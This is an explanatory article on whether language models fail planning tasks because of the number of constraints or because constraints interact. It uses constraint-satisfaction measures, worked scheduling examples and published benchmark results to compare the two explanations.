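# Interacting constraints versus many constraints as causes of planning failure in language models

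## What is the difference between many constraints and interacting constraints?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft travel itineraries, class timetables and work schedules. These are planning tasks, in which the model makes a set of decisions and the result must obey a set of rules, or constraints. A traveller may want a hotel that takes pets, no flight before noon, a different restaurant every evening and a total bill under $1,500. Models often write plans that meet most of the constraints but break one, which can make the whole plan useless. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, models scored fairly well on individual requirements, but even the best produced a fully correct travel plan in only 35.0% of cases.

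A language model may fail at a planning task because the list of constraints is long, which gives it many chances to make a mistake. It may also fail because the constraints interact. For example, an expensive hotel can use up the money for dinner, and a late museum ticket can use up the time for lunch. A checklist might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because researchers usually make planning tasks harder by adding constraints, and new constraints tend to interact with existing ones.

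### Decisions, scope, tightness and coupling

The vocabulary for separating the two comes from constraint satisfaction, a branch of computer science. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) describes a problem as a set of variables, each with a domain of possible values, and a set of relations that must hold among them. In its example of a university exam timetable, the variables are the times and places of the exams. One constraint keeps each room within its capacity, and another prevents two exams from being held at the same time if they share students. In planning, the variables are decisions, and a plan gives each decision a value. A plan is feasible if it violates no hard constraint, meaning one that must hold rather than a preference.

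The constraint count is the number of constraints stated in the task. The scope of a constraint is the set of decisions it involves. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a robot that schedules casting, drilling and bolting. The constraint "drilling must start before bolting" has a scope of two decisions. A rule such as "casting may not start at time 1" would have a scope of one.

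A constraint's tightness is the share of value combinations within its scope that it forbids. *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011) instead defines tightness as the number of forbidden combinations, and *Binary Encodings of Non-binary Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2011) uses the complement, "looseness", which is the share that a constraint allows. A share is more useful here than a count because it lets us compare constraints whose scopes differ in size.

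Coupling is the degree to which a choice for one decision changes which choices remain allowed for others. In the textbook's robot schedule, for example, bolting must also start exactly three time units after casting, and casting and drilling may not start together. If casting starts at time 1, bolting must start at 4, and drilling can start only at 2 or 3. Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) define coupling in almost the same way in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, a paper on robot planning, as the extent to which a plan's decisions cannot be made independently.

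A constraint graph shows which decisions may interact. It has a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions that share a constraint. Researchers summarise these graphs with measures such as density (the share of possible lines that are present) and treewidth (roughly, how many decisions a planner must consider together).

### One office, three visits, two sets of rules

A small example can separate the number of constraints from the interaction between them. An office expects visits from an auditor, a builder and a client, and each visit can take slot 1, 2 or 3. With no rules, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans.

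In Version A the office has plenty of rooms, but each visitor is unavailable in one slot: the auditor in slot 1, the builder in slot 2 and the client in slot 3. Each visit can take either of two slots, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans are valid. In Version B all three visitors are free all day, but there is only one meeting room. This creates three mutual exclusions (constraints that two activities may not share a slot), one for each pair of visitors. The visits must therefore take different slots, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 valid plans.

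| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint count | 3 | 3 |
| Scope of each constraint | one visit | two visits |
| Tightness of each constraint | 1 of 3 values | 3 of 9 pairs |
| Valid plans | 8 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Lines in the constraint graph | 0 | 3 |
| Success if each visit is chosen separately | 100% | 22%, with random picks |

Both versions have the same number of constraints, and the constraints are equally tight, since each forbids one third of the combinations in its scope. The versions differ in the last row, which shows the result of component-wise choice. Suppose the office manager schedules each visit separately, obeying any rule about that visit alone and ignoring the other two visits. In Version A this cannot fail. In Version B no rule concerns one visit alone, so every slot looks acceptable for every visitor, and random picks produce a valid plan only 6 times in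 27, or 22%. Random picks are a generous assumption, because a manager who gives every visitor the earliest slot puts all three in slot 1 and fails every time. A language model that consistently favoured morning appointments would do the same.

The small difference in the number of valid plans (8 against 6) does not explain the drop. Adding three more bans to Version A, so that each visitor has one slot left, doubles the number of constraints to six and leaves only one of the 27 possible plans valid. Component-wise choice still finds that plan every time, because the constraints are not coupled.

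Version B is also not very hard. A manager who places the visits in turn, and checks each against the ones already placed, always succeeds. That stops being true if neither the auditor nor the builder can come in slot 3. Put the client in slot 1 and the auditor in slot 2, and the builder has nowhere to go, although both placements passed every check at the time. Rossi and colleagues call this a local inconsistency: a partial set of choices that satisfies all the relevant constraints but cannot be extended to some further decision. Avoiding it takes looking ahead, or backing up after a dead end. (The two new bans also raise the count from three to five, so even this toy example gets harder along both dimensions at once.)

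The number of constraints also depends on wording. The manager could replace the three exclusions in Version B with one sentence, "no two visits may share a slot". Constraint programmers call this rule all-different, and Rossi and colleagues give it as the standard example of a global constraint. They concede that the term has no clear definition; here it means a constraint whose scope is all or most of the plan. The count falls from three to one and the tightness of the single rule rises to 21 of 27, but the valid plans and the constraint graph stay the same. The manager could also add that the three slot numbers must sum to six. Every valid plan already satisfies this, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the constraint is redundant. It raises the count without ruling out any more plans. The right redundant constraints can even help a conventional solver by exposing dead ends sooner.

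Coupling is therefore a property of the problem, whereas the number of constraints depends partly on how the problem is worded. The number can still matter, because a language model works from the text and has more to keep track of in four sentences than in one, regardless of what they forbid.

### Shared budgets and fixed entry times

In real plans, limits on money and time couple choices more often than simple exclusions do. For example, a plan might need three items that each cost 40 or 70, with a cap of 150 on the total. Buying the more expensive version of all three costs 210 and breaks the cap. No single choice is at fault, because any one of the expensive items fits with two cheap ones (70 + 40 + 40 = 150). A running total gives little warning, because after two expensive items it is 140, still under the cap, but even the cheap version of the third item would exceed it.

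Travel planning has the same structure on a larger scale. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, point out that the choice of hotel depends on a budget that transport and dining have already drawn on. They write the full set of constraints as

$$C = \left(\bigcup_{i=1}^{m} C_i\right) \cup C^{\text{global}},$$

where each $C_i$ holds the rules local to one of $m$ subtasks (transport, meals, sights, lodging) and $C^{\text{global}}$ holds those that cut across subtasks. A constraint can be local in this sense and still couple decisions. "Never eat at the same restaurant twice" sits entirely within the meals, and it links every meal to every other.

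Models do overspend in the way the three items suggest. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which describes a system that splits a trip among several cooperating model agents, breaks down 68 budget failures. In 42 of them (62%), the planner spent too much in the first two days and left too little for the rest. The other 26 came from small errors in tracking the budget that built up across days. Only the early overspending looks like a clear failure to handle coupling. Tracking errors are bookkeeping slips, which are likely to increase with the number of purchases, so a broken budget does not by itself prove that interaction caused the failure. In the facility location task in *ConstraintBench* (2026), where the model chooses which sites to open, models tended to open slightly too many, so the total fixed cost exceeded the budget although the solutions were otherwise largely correct.

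The three-item budget also shows that a constraint graph marks where coupling can occur but not how strong it is, which depends on the numbers. The rule mentions all three items, so the graph is a triangle whatever the cap. A cap of 210 forbids nothing, so there is no coupling. A cap of 180 forbids one of the eight plans, and a cap of 150 forbids four. A cap of 120 allows only the all-cheap plan, and there is again no coupling, because the more expensive version of each item is ruled out whatever is chosen for the other two. The one budget rule then amounts to three separate bans. Pan and colleagues make a related point about their own mathematical setting, where two systems with the same pattern of connections can differ in a property that makes them easy to solve exactly, solely because their coefficients have different signs.

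Time couples decisions through order. *WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark of trips in European cities, opens with a day in Paris: entry to the Louvre at 10:00, a gallery closure at 13:00 and a train that leaves at 15:20. Its general rule for two consecutive activities $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j,$$

so that activity $j$ can start ($s_j$) only after activity $i$ has finished ($f_i$), the traveller has covered the distance ($\tau_{ij}$), and a buffer for queues or security has passed ($\delta_j$). Put some illustrative numbers on the Paris day. If the station is 30 minutes away and the train needs an hour's buffer, lunch has to end by 13:50. A two-hour visit from 10:00 leaves 110 minutes for lunch, ignoring the walk to the restaurant. The same visit from 11:00 leaves 50. A restaurant that needs 75 minutes is therefore possible or impossible depending on a museum ticket,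 and nothing on the restaurant's own page would reveal it.

*WorldTravel* calls a task "greedy-solvable" if local choices are enough to solve it, and puts two older benchmarks, TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel, in that class. Yuan and colleagues test their method on the same two benchmarks but describe travel planning as tightly coupled. The disagreement is partly a matter of degree, since a loose budget couples choices less than a tight one does. It also arises because Yuan and colleagues use "coupled" in a second sense, for a prompt that presents all the subtasks and rules to the model at once. Such a prompt would be a burden even if none of the rules interacted, so the burden they describe is at least as much about quantity as about interaction.

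### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

The count hypothesis is that models fail because they have to read, remember and check many constraints, and may make a mistake on each one. Results in *LexiCon* (2025) fit this hypothesis. It gave models planning problems with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 constraints. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the optimal plan in 76%, 30%, 26%, 10% and 0% of cases respectively. But all the constraints in a problem apply to the same sequence of moves, so a tenth constraint may also interact with the other nine.

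The coupling hypothesis is that models fail because they decide parts of a plan without working out how each choice affects the rest. *DeepPlanning* interprets its results this way, as difficulty in combining individually correct actions into a coherent whole. But a model that occasionally broke each rule in a long list would also score well per rule and poorly per plan. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025), a scheduling benchmark, states that "constraint interaction—not graph depth—is the bottleneck". Graph depth refers to chains of jobs that must be done in order, so this claim compares interaction with depth, not with the number of constraints.

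One proposed mechanism, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, is that a model writes its answer from left to right, which makes it hard, though not impossible, to account for parts of the plan it has not written yet. They proposed this for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It should apply less to later reasoning models, which can try out and discard partial plans before they answer.

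The hypotheses come apart when only one quantity moves:

| Change to the task | Count hypothesis | Coupling hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Count rises, coupling does not (Version A with six bans instead of three) | success falls | success stays level |
| Coupling rises, count does not (Version A becomes Version B) | success stays level | success falls |

Both hypotheses could be true. Success would then fall in each row, and perhaps fall further when the two changes are combined than the separate drops would suggest. If success stayed level in both rows, the failures would probably have another cause. One possible cause is misreading how durations work, which is how *ConstraintBench* explains why its models consistently gave tasks fewer time periods than they needed.

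Li and colleagues' course-planning test shows why ordinary benchmark results rarely isolate one cause of failure. The model assigns class sections to rooms. A capacity limit can be checked one section at a time, while the rule against double-booking links all the sections that could be assigned to the same room at the same hour. From the easy level to the hard level, the number of courses doubles from 5 to 10, so there is more to track. The number of sections per room also rises, from 3.39 to 5.02, so there is more competition for rooms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 7.25% to 0.25%. Some plans failed because the model left out sections as the description grew longer, which suggests trouble with quantity, but many complete plans were also infeasible. The pass rates don't show how much of the fall came from the number of constraints and how much from their interaction.

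## How much failure would the number of constraints predict by itself?

Suppose a model meets each constraint in a task with the same probability $p$, and that breaking one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. Its chance of meeting the first two is $p \times p$, and its chance of meeting all $n$ is

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n.$$

The independence baseline is the whole-plan success rate we would expect from the number of constraints alone. A model that independently meets each constraint 95% of the time would meet all of them in 77% of plans with five constraints and 46% of plans with fifteen. If some constraints are harder than others, the baseline is the product of their separate success rates, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$.

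So a large gap between per-constraint and whole-plan scores does not prove that the constraints interact. To detect an interaction, we must at least compare whole-plan success with the baseline.

### Above and below the baseline

The office with three visits shows how coupling can lower the success rate. Suppose the manager picks all three slots at random. In both versions, each rule holds two thirds of the time, so the baseline is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or 30%. Version A, where each visitor is unavailable in one slot, matches the baseline, with 8 valid plans out of 27. Version B, where the visitors share one room, has only 6, or 22%. Once the auditor and the builder are in different slots, only one slot remains for the client, so meeting one exclusion makes it harder to meet both of the others.

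A different manager would beat the baseline with the same rules. Suppose he schedules carefully on half of all days and puts everybody in slot 1 on the rest. Each exclusion then holds half the time, which gives a baseline of 1/8, but half of his schedules are valid because his violations all fall on the same days. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names both kinds of dependence, calling one constraint "interfering" if satisfying it lowers the expected satisfaction of another and "enhancing" if satisfying it raises it.

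Violations can also cluster when constraints don't interact, because some tasks are harder than others or because a model misreads the whole request. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a team game about cutting the right wires with the help of a manual, teams succeeded 79% of the time when they needed one cut. If each cut succeeded independently at that rate, teams would succeed 31% of the time when they needed five. They succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out how to communicate for the first cut could reuse the method for the rest.

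When the per-constraint score is high, whole-plan success also can't fall far below the baseline. Suppose 100 plans have five constraints each and a per-constraint score of 95%, which means 25 violations in total. The number of plans that satisfy all their constraints can range from 75, if every violation falls in a different plan, to 95, if the violations are packed five to a plan. The baseline is 77%, so at that score even severe interference could lower whole-plan success by only two more points. Interference would have to show up mainly as a lower per-constraint score, and a baseline calculated from that lower score would hide it.

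### Tests of the product rule

Benchmarks often assume the product rule. *SWE-IF* (2025), which tests whether models follow instructions while writing code, uses the product rule without testing it to explain why most advanced models score below 50 with three or more instructions. The direct tests of the product rule also come from instruction following, where a model writes a text or a program under instructions about length, format and wording. These tasks are not planning, but a program can check each instruction separately, and researchers can add instructions without changing the underlying task.

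Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten instructions chosen not to contradict one another. They predicted how often models would follow all the instructions in a task by multiplying the success rates for each instruction given alone. These predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points at five instructions and 34 at ten. When they instead multiplied success rates measured for each instruction alongside the others, the average errors fell to 4 and 2 points.

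OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. If that rate held and failures were independent, it would follow all ten instructions in a prompt 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), but it did so only 21% of the time. With ten instructions in the prompt, its success rate on each one fell to 85%, which predicts 20% (0.85¹⁰). Failures among a given number of instructions were therefore close to independent, but each instruction became harder to follow as more were added. That extra difficulty could come from having more to keep track of or from instructions that make one another harder, and the match between 20% and 21% doesn't show which.

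A second benchmark from Harada and colleagues suggests how easily an interaction between constraints can be mistaken for an effect of their number. It attaches up to six style rules to short programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed one rule 96% of the time and all six 1% of the time, and its success rate declined smoothly in between. Most of that decline may come from a single pair of rules. Suppose the model can never follow two particular rules together, and otherwise follows each rule independently 96% of the time. If all combinations are equally common, that pair appears in 1 of 15 prompts with two rules, two thirds of prompts with five and every prompt with six.

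| Rules in the prompt | Observed | Independence (0.96ⁿ) | Independence plus one clashing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| 3 | 67% | 88% | 71% |
| 4 | 48% | 85% | 51% |
| 5 | 29% | 82% | 27% |
| 6 | 1% | 78% | 0% |

The last column is only a reconstruction, but it stays within four points of the data throughout. One rule in the pair is clearly the limit on line length. The model kept its lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time when all six applied. Harada and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing number of instructions. A more specific cause may be the rule that requires a standard licence notice, which has long lines, although they did not test that pair separately. The two rules are logically compatible, since the model could have wrapped the lines.

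In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured how often models followed each of 22 instructions alone. For all 231 pairs, they then compared the product of the two rates with how often models followed both instructions together. Fifteen pairs were impossible to satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, joint success was significantly below the product in about 12% of the remaining pairs, though this figure is best treated as rough because it falls just outside the reported confidence interval (4.6% to 11.6%). The model always wrote exactly five bullet points or included a section of assumptions when asked for either alone, but never did both when asked for both. Joint success exceeded the product in even more pairs. For instance, a request for named sources often worked well with a request for an extra section in which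 to put them.

Anand and Chattaraj conclude that conflicts between pairs of instructions drive the overall decline in instruction following, but GPT-5-mini declined the most of the three models they tested despite having the fewest conflicting pairs. It followed only 20% of instructions when a prompt contained twenty. They attribute its decline to the accumulation of instructions instead.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reaches the conclusion most favourable to the count hypothesis. Vasileva tested 15 models with one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types, and measured the association between failures on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (two constraints always fail together). The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. Most of this association came from shared features of the output, since a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks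 every rule that depends on the sentence count. Even for the best model, GPT-5.5, the rate of satisfying every constraint at once fell below 50% at seven constraints.

The near-independence is partly due to how the combinations were selected. Vasileva's generator rejected draws whose constraints could not all be satisfied, which was about 32% of draws at four constraints and 98% at twelve. The combinations that remained at high counts therefore had unusually few conflicts, whereas a planner cannot discard a trip because its budget and train times conflict.

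Her pooled figures also show why the baseline has to be calculated separately for each model. Across all 15 models, the average per-constraint rate at eight constraints was about 41%. If constraints failed independently at that rate, less than 0.1% of responses (0.41⁸) would meet all eight, but 5.7% did. The average combines strong models, which often meet every constraint and account for most of the complete successes, with weak ones that almost never do. Failures can also cluster heavily within a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual constraints and satisfied 39.4% of whole prompts, so it nearly always got everything right or almost everything wrong. It also used the required answer markers in only 47% of responses. Vasileva reads missing markers as a sign that the model's reasoning had leaked into the scored text, which would break many rules at once.

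Results were also above the baseline in *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with up to three format constraints spread over a conversation. With three constraints, most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. If the constraints had failed independently, they would have kept only 3% of a 16% rate or 17% of a 41% rate. Selection probably helped here too, because the test includes only tasks that a strong model had answered fully correctly at least once in eight attempts. Constraints from early in the conversation failed no more often than recent ones, which suggests that the models were not simply forgetting them.

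In these studies, failures can be nearly independent, cluster together, or interfere with each other, depending on the rules and on how the researchers filtered them. For planning, $p^n$ is therefore a reference line, and results that match it need a closer look.

### What LexiCon's decline can and cannot tell us

The reference line at first seems to work for *LexiCon*, the planning benchmark in which o3's success rate fell from 76% to zero. The benchmark's software starts with an ordinary planning problem and calculates a shortest solution. It then generates constraints that this solution violates, checks that the problem is still solvable, and discards any redundant constraints. Templates turn the result into plain English.

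The constraints are temporal, meaning they apply to the sequence of situations a plan passes through. There are five kinds: something must always be true, must be true at some point, may be true during at most one stretch, must come before something else, or must follow it. In one example, an agent in a small grid of rooms has to reach a red ball. It must never unlock the green door and must visit room 1 at some point, and after that a purple box must end up in room 3.

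There are five environments:

- BabyAI, the grid of rooms
- Blocksworld, the puzzle about stacking blocks
- Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages
- Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets
- AlfWorld, a set of household chores

The tests covered five reasoning models (o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking) and four models without explicit reasoning. The main score is the share of problems solved with an optimal plan, one that reaches the goal, obeys every constraint and uses as few actions as possible. The benchmark also reports the share solved with a valid plan, which may use extra actions. The models without explicit reasoning did poorly even with one constraint. GPT-4.1, for example, found an optimal plan for 3% of one-constraint Blocksworld problems and a valid one for 16%.

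These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and no published LexiCon results for 2026 models have turned up. Newer models may well do better. On *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), another constraint-based planning benchmark, written in Bangla, GPT-6.1 Sol gave exactly the right answer 98.7% of the time.

The simplest comparison for Blocksworld raises $p$, o3's 76% success rate with one constraint, to higher powers. The last column of the table is based on a different assumption, explained below.

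| Constraints | o3, optimal plans | 0.76ⁿ | Baseline if o3 solved 90% with no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% | 39% |
| 7 | 10% | 15% | 28% |
| 10 | 0% | 6% | 17% |

The second and third columns are roughly similar, but this is weak evidence that the number of constraints explains the decline, partly because each figure comes from only 30 runs. A score of 76% is about 23 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from 59% to 88%. Raising those limits to the fifth power gives 7% and 53%, so a wide range of results at five constraints would have looked like a match.

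Plan length is a more serious problem. Adding a constraint can never shorten the shortest valid plan, and LexiCon chooses constraints in order to lengthen it. In the red-ball example, the optimal plan grows from 4 actions to 14. A longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if it handles every constraint perfectly. If it got each action right 98% of the time, it would complete 92% of 4-action plans and 75% of 14-action plans. LexiCon's charts show the average optimal length next to each constraint count because the two change together. o3's mistake on the red-ball problem also fits this explanation. It tried to pick up the box without facing it, which breaks the basic rules of the environment but none of the three added constraints.

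The comparison also assumes that o3 would solve every problem if there were no constraints. Let $b$ be its success rate on the unconstrained problems. The baseline is then

$$P(n) = b\,p^n,$$

and the 76% at one constraint is $b \times p$, not $p$. LexiCon's charts include results for unconstrained problems, so the baseline should start from o3's score there. The choice matters a great deal. If $b$ were 90%, $p$ would be 84% and the baseline would be the last column of the table. The observed results would then fall well below it at every count after the first, which is what we would expect if the constraints interfered with one another. Zero successes in 30 runs would be unremarkable at a true rate of 6%, with a probability of about one in seven, but very unlikely at 17%. The same data can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on a score that has nothing to do with constraints.

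Even a much closer match would not show that the number of constraints alone explains the failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten coding models on 280 chains of twenty requests each. A constant failure rate per request, compounded twenty times, came within 3 points of every model's actual success rate. The failure rate was calculated from the same data, which makes the match less impressive. It also hid the fact that some chains were much harder than others. All ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed 44, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one of each.

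A success curve whose shape clearly differs from $p^n$ would be more informative. Under $p^n$, each new constraint removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so there is no threshold at which performance drops suddenly. *WorldTravel* reports such a threshold at about ten constraints. But either an overloaded model or a tightly coupled problem could produce a threshold, and we cannot tell which is responsible by changing only the number of constraints.

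## How can interaction be varied while the number of constraints stays fixed?

An experimenter who wants to change only the interaction first runs into some arithmetic. Suppose a task has $n$ decisions and $c$ constraints, and each constraint links a different pair of decisions. There are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so

$$\text{graph density} = \frac{c}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Fixing $n$ and $c$ also fixes the density. Six constraints among six decisions always give a density of 6/15, or 40%. When $n$ is fixed, density is the constraint count divided by a constant, so it can't measure interaction separately from the number of constraints.

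The standard method for generating random test problems has the same limitation. It takes four parameters, which Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, write as $(n, m, p_1, p_2)$: the number of decisions, the number of values each can take, the density and the tightness. They tested a solver on problems with 20 decisions at densities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, which correspond to 38, 95 and 190 constraints. If a language model did worse on the densest of these problems, the cause could be the interaction or the fivefold increase in the number of constraints.

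To vary the interaction without changing the number of constraints, an experimenter has to rearrange the lines in the constraint graph, change the number of decisions, or change the scope of the constraints.

### Six exclusions in three arrangements

Suppose six activities must be assigned to four time slots, and six pairs of activities cannot share a slot. Without those exclusions, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans. The six exclusions could form a ring, in which each activity clashes with two neighbours, or two separate triangles. They could also all fall within a group of four activities that clash with one another, leaving the other two free to take any slot.

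| | Ring | Two triangles | Block of four, two free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Graph density | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Valid plans with four slots | 732 of 4,096 | 576 of 4,096 | 384 of 4,096 |
| Valid plans with three slots | 66 of 729 | 36 of 729 | 0 of 729 |

With four slots, each triangle has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 valid arrangements, so two triangles have 24 × 24 = 576. The block also has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid arrangements, and the two free activities can each take any of the four slots, so the total is 24 × 4 × 4 = 384. A ring of six with $k$ slots has $(k-1)^6 + (k-1)$ valid arrangements, which is 732 when $k$ is 4.

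The totals differ because an activity's rivals clash with each other in some arrangements but not in others. In the ring, an activity's two rivals do not clash with each other, so they can share a slot and leave three open. In a triangle, the two rivals must take different slots, which always leaves two open. In the block, the three rivals must take three different slots, which leaves only one open.

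A manager who picks every slot at random satisfies each exclusion three quarters of the time in all three arrangements, so the independence baseline is (3/4)⁶, or 17.8%, for each. His actual success rate is 17.9% for the ring, 14.1% for the triangles and 9.4% for the block. The ring is very slightly above the baseline, so adding lines to a constraint graph does not always increase interference.

With three slots, the block becomes impossible to schedule because each of its four activities needs a different slot. The ring and the triangles have the same number of exclusions but can still be solved.

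### Changing the number of decisions or the scope

Six exclusions can also apply to a different number of activities. Among four activities, they cover every possible pair, for a density of 100%. Among twelve, they can form six unconnected pairs, for a density of 9%. With four slots, random picks succeed 9.4% of the time in the small task and 17.8% in the large one. But the large task also has three times as many activities to place, so a model has to write a longer plan and has more chances to leave something out. Adding eight activities with no exclusions to the block of four gives both tasks twelve activities, six exclusions and a density of 9%, so they differ only in how the exclusions are arranged.

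The two versions of the office example differ in scope, with three bans on single visits in the first and three exclusions between pairs in the second. Widening a constraint's scope usually changes its tightness too. With four slots, a rule that two activities may not share a slot forbids 25% of combinations, while the same rule for three activities forbids 62.5%.

Some rules can cover more activities without becoming tighter. With four slots, consider the rule "the slot numbers of these activities must not add up to a multiple of four". For one activity, it forbids slot 4. For two, it forbids 4 of the 16 pairs, and for three, 16 of the 64 triples. The tightness is always 25%, so an experimenter could write six such rules and increase the number of activities each covers without changing the number of rules, their tightness or much of their wording. The remaining difference is that rules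 covering more activities require more arithmetic, and a model might fail for that reason.

### Width, treewidth and the order of decisions

Constraint researchers have measures of arrangement that capture more than density, such as width. For a given order in which a planner makes decisions, the width is the largest number of lines that run from any one decision back to earlier ones. The width of the graph is the smallest width of any order.

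Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) uses width to give a condition under which a planner never has to undo a choice. Suppose that any valid choices for fewer than $k$ decisions can be extended to one more decision. If $k$ is greater than the width, a planner that follows the right order and checks each choice against the earlier ones will never reach a dead end. With mutual exclusions, $k$ is at least the number of slots, because each earlier activity can block only one slot.

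The ring and the triangles have a width of 2, and the block has a width of 3. With four slots, a manager who checks each activity against those already placed therefore succeeds every time in all three arrangements. The differences in the table matter only to a manager who picks slots without checking. A model that checked as it went could score equally well on all three even if it could not handle tasks that require looking ahead.

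The order in which activities are scheduled matters more when one activity conflicts with many others. Suppose a conference has four slots, a keynote and six workshops, and the workshops may overlap with each other but not with the keynote. If the organiser places the keynote first, every workshop can go in any of the three remaining slots. If he places the workshops first, at random, they occupy all four slots 38% of the time, leaving none for the keynote. The constraints are the same in both cases. For a language model that writes a schedule from left to right, the order in which the prompt asks for the events could have the same effect.

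The keynote problem can be compared with a chain of seven events in which no event can share a slot with the next. Both problems have six exclusions, a density of 29% and 2,916 valid plans out of 16,384, and their numbers of valid plans would also match for any other number of slots. But with four slots the chain has no dead ends in any order, because each event conflicts with at most two others. If a model did worse on the keynote problem only when the keynote came last, neither the number of constraints nor the scarcity of valid plans could explain it.

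Treewidth measures how many decisions a planner has to consider together. The calculation groups the decisions into overlapping clusters so that both ends of every line appear together in at least one cluster. The clusters are linked into a tree, and those that contain a given decision must form a connected part of it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, using the grouping that makes the largest cluster as small as possible. A chain has a treewidth of 1, the ring and the triangles 2, and the block 3.

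An exact solver can work through the clusters one at a time. With $d$ values per decision and a treewidth of $w$, each cluster has up to $d^{\,w+1}$ combinations, so the running time depends much more on the treewidth than on the total number of constraints. Width can be low even when treewidth is high. For example, a 10-by-10 grid of decisions, each linked to its immediate neighbours, has a width of only 2 but a treewidth of 10. Large problems with the same number of constraints can have a low or a high treewidth. An experiment on logic formulas uses this contrast by comparing "ladders", which have low treewidth, with "expanders", which have high treewidth.

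In related work on robot planning, Pan and colleagues measure coupling by the smallest number of discrete commitments that make the rest of the problem easy to solve. For example, a planner must at first consider the movements of a person and a bag jointly, but once the person is carrying the bag, it can plan the person's path alone. If we apply this measure loosely to the six exclusions, fixing one activity turns the ring into a chain, but removing every loop takes two fixed activities for the pair of triangles and two for the block. The ranking by treewidth is different, because there the triangles tie with the ring. Since the measures can disagree, anyone who calls one task "more coupled" than another needs to specify the measure.

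### Why constrainedness does not measure coupling

Gent and colleagues proposed a measure of how constrained a family of problems is, which they call constrainedness and write as κ (the Greek letter kappa). It compares the average number of solutions, $\langle Sol\rangle$, with the number of possible plans, $|S|$:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\log_2 \langle Sol\rangle}{\log_2 |S|}.$$

κ is 0 if every plan is valid and 1 if the problems have one solution on average. Random problems tend to switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable when κ is between about 0.75 and 1.

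To estimate the number of solutions, Gent and colleagues start with all possible plans and multiply by the share that each constraint allows. If constraint $i$ has tightness $t_i$ and decision $j$ has $m_j$ possible values, this gives

$$\kappa = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2(1-t_i)}{\sum_j \log_2 m_j}.$$

The formula contains the number of constraints, their tightness and the number of values for each decision. It contains nothing about which decisions each constraint links. For the six exclusions with four slots, it gives

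$$\kappa = \frac{-6\log_2(3/4)}{6\log_2 4} \approx 0.208$$

for the ring, the triangles and the block alike. With three slots, it gives 0.369 for all of them. The two versions of the office example also share a κ of 0.369, although the visits in one version are completely uncoupled.

With three slots, the formula predicts 64 valid plans. The ring has 66 and the triangles have 36, but the block has none, even though its κ is far below the range in which random problems usually become unsolvable. This is consistent with Gent and colleagues' point that κ describes a family of problems, not an individual one. Random problems with three slots switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable when each activity has an average of 4.6 rivals. Activities in these arrangements average two, so the block is a rare exception in a mostly solvable family.

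Constrainedness (κ) can still serve as a rough control. If two sets of tasks have the same κ and the same number of possible plans, the formula predicts the same average number of valid plans for both. But many loose constraints can give the same κ as a few tight ones, so an experimenter also has to match the number of constraints and their tightness. The experimenter also has to count the valid plans in the chosen tasks, because the formula predicts only an average.

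### What else has to stay the same

Several other features of a task can change along with the arrangement:

- Tightness: an exclusion forbids a quarter of pairs with four slots but a third with three. Arrangements should be compared at the same number of slots.
- Number of valid plans: the block has about half as many as the ring with four slots, so even random guesses do worse. The chain and the keynote problem avoid this difference. Where no matched pair exists, an experimenter can generate many tasks and compare those with similar totals.
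- Redundancy: with only two slots, any five of the ring's exclusions imply the sixth, so a prompt with six constraints has only five that do any work. With three or four slots, all six matter.
- Prompt length: one rule that covers four activities is shorter than six rules about pairs. Neutral text can make up the difference.
- Plan length: a task with more decisions requires a longer answer, and *LexiCon* showed how adding constraints can also lengthen the shortest valid plan.
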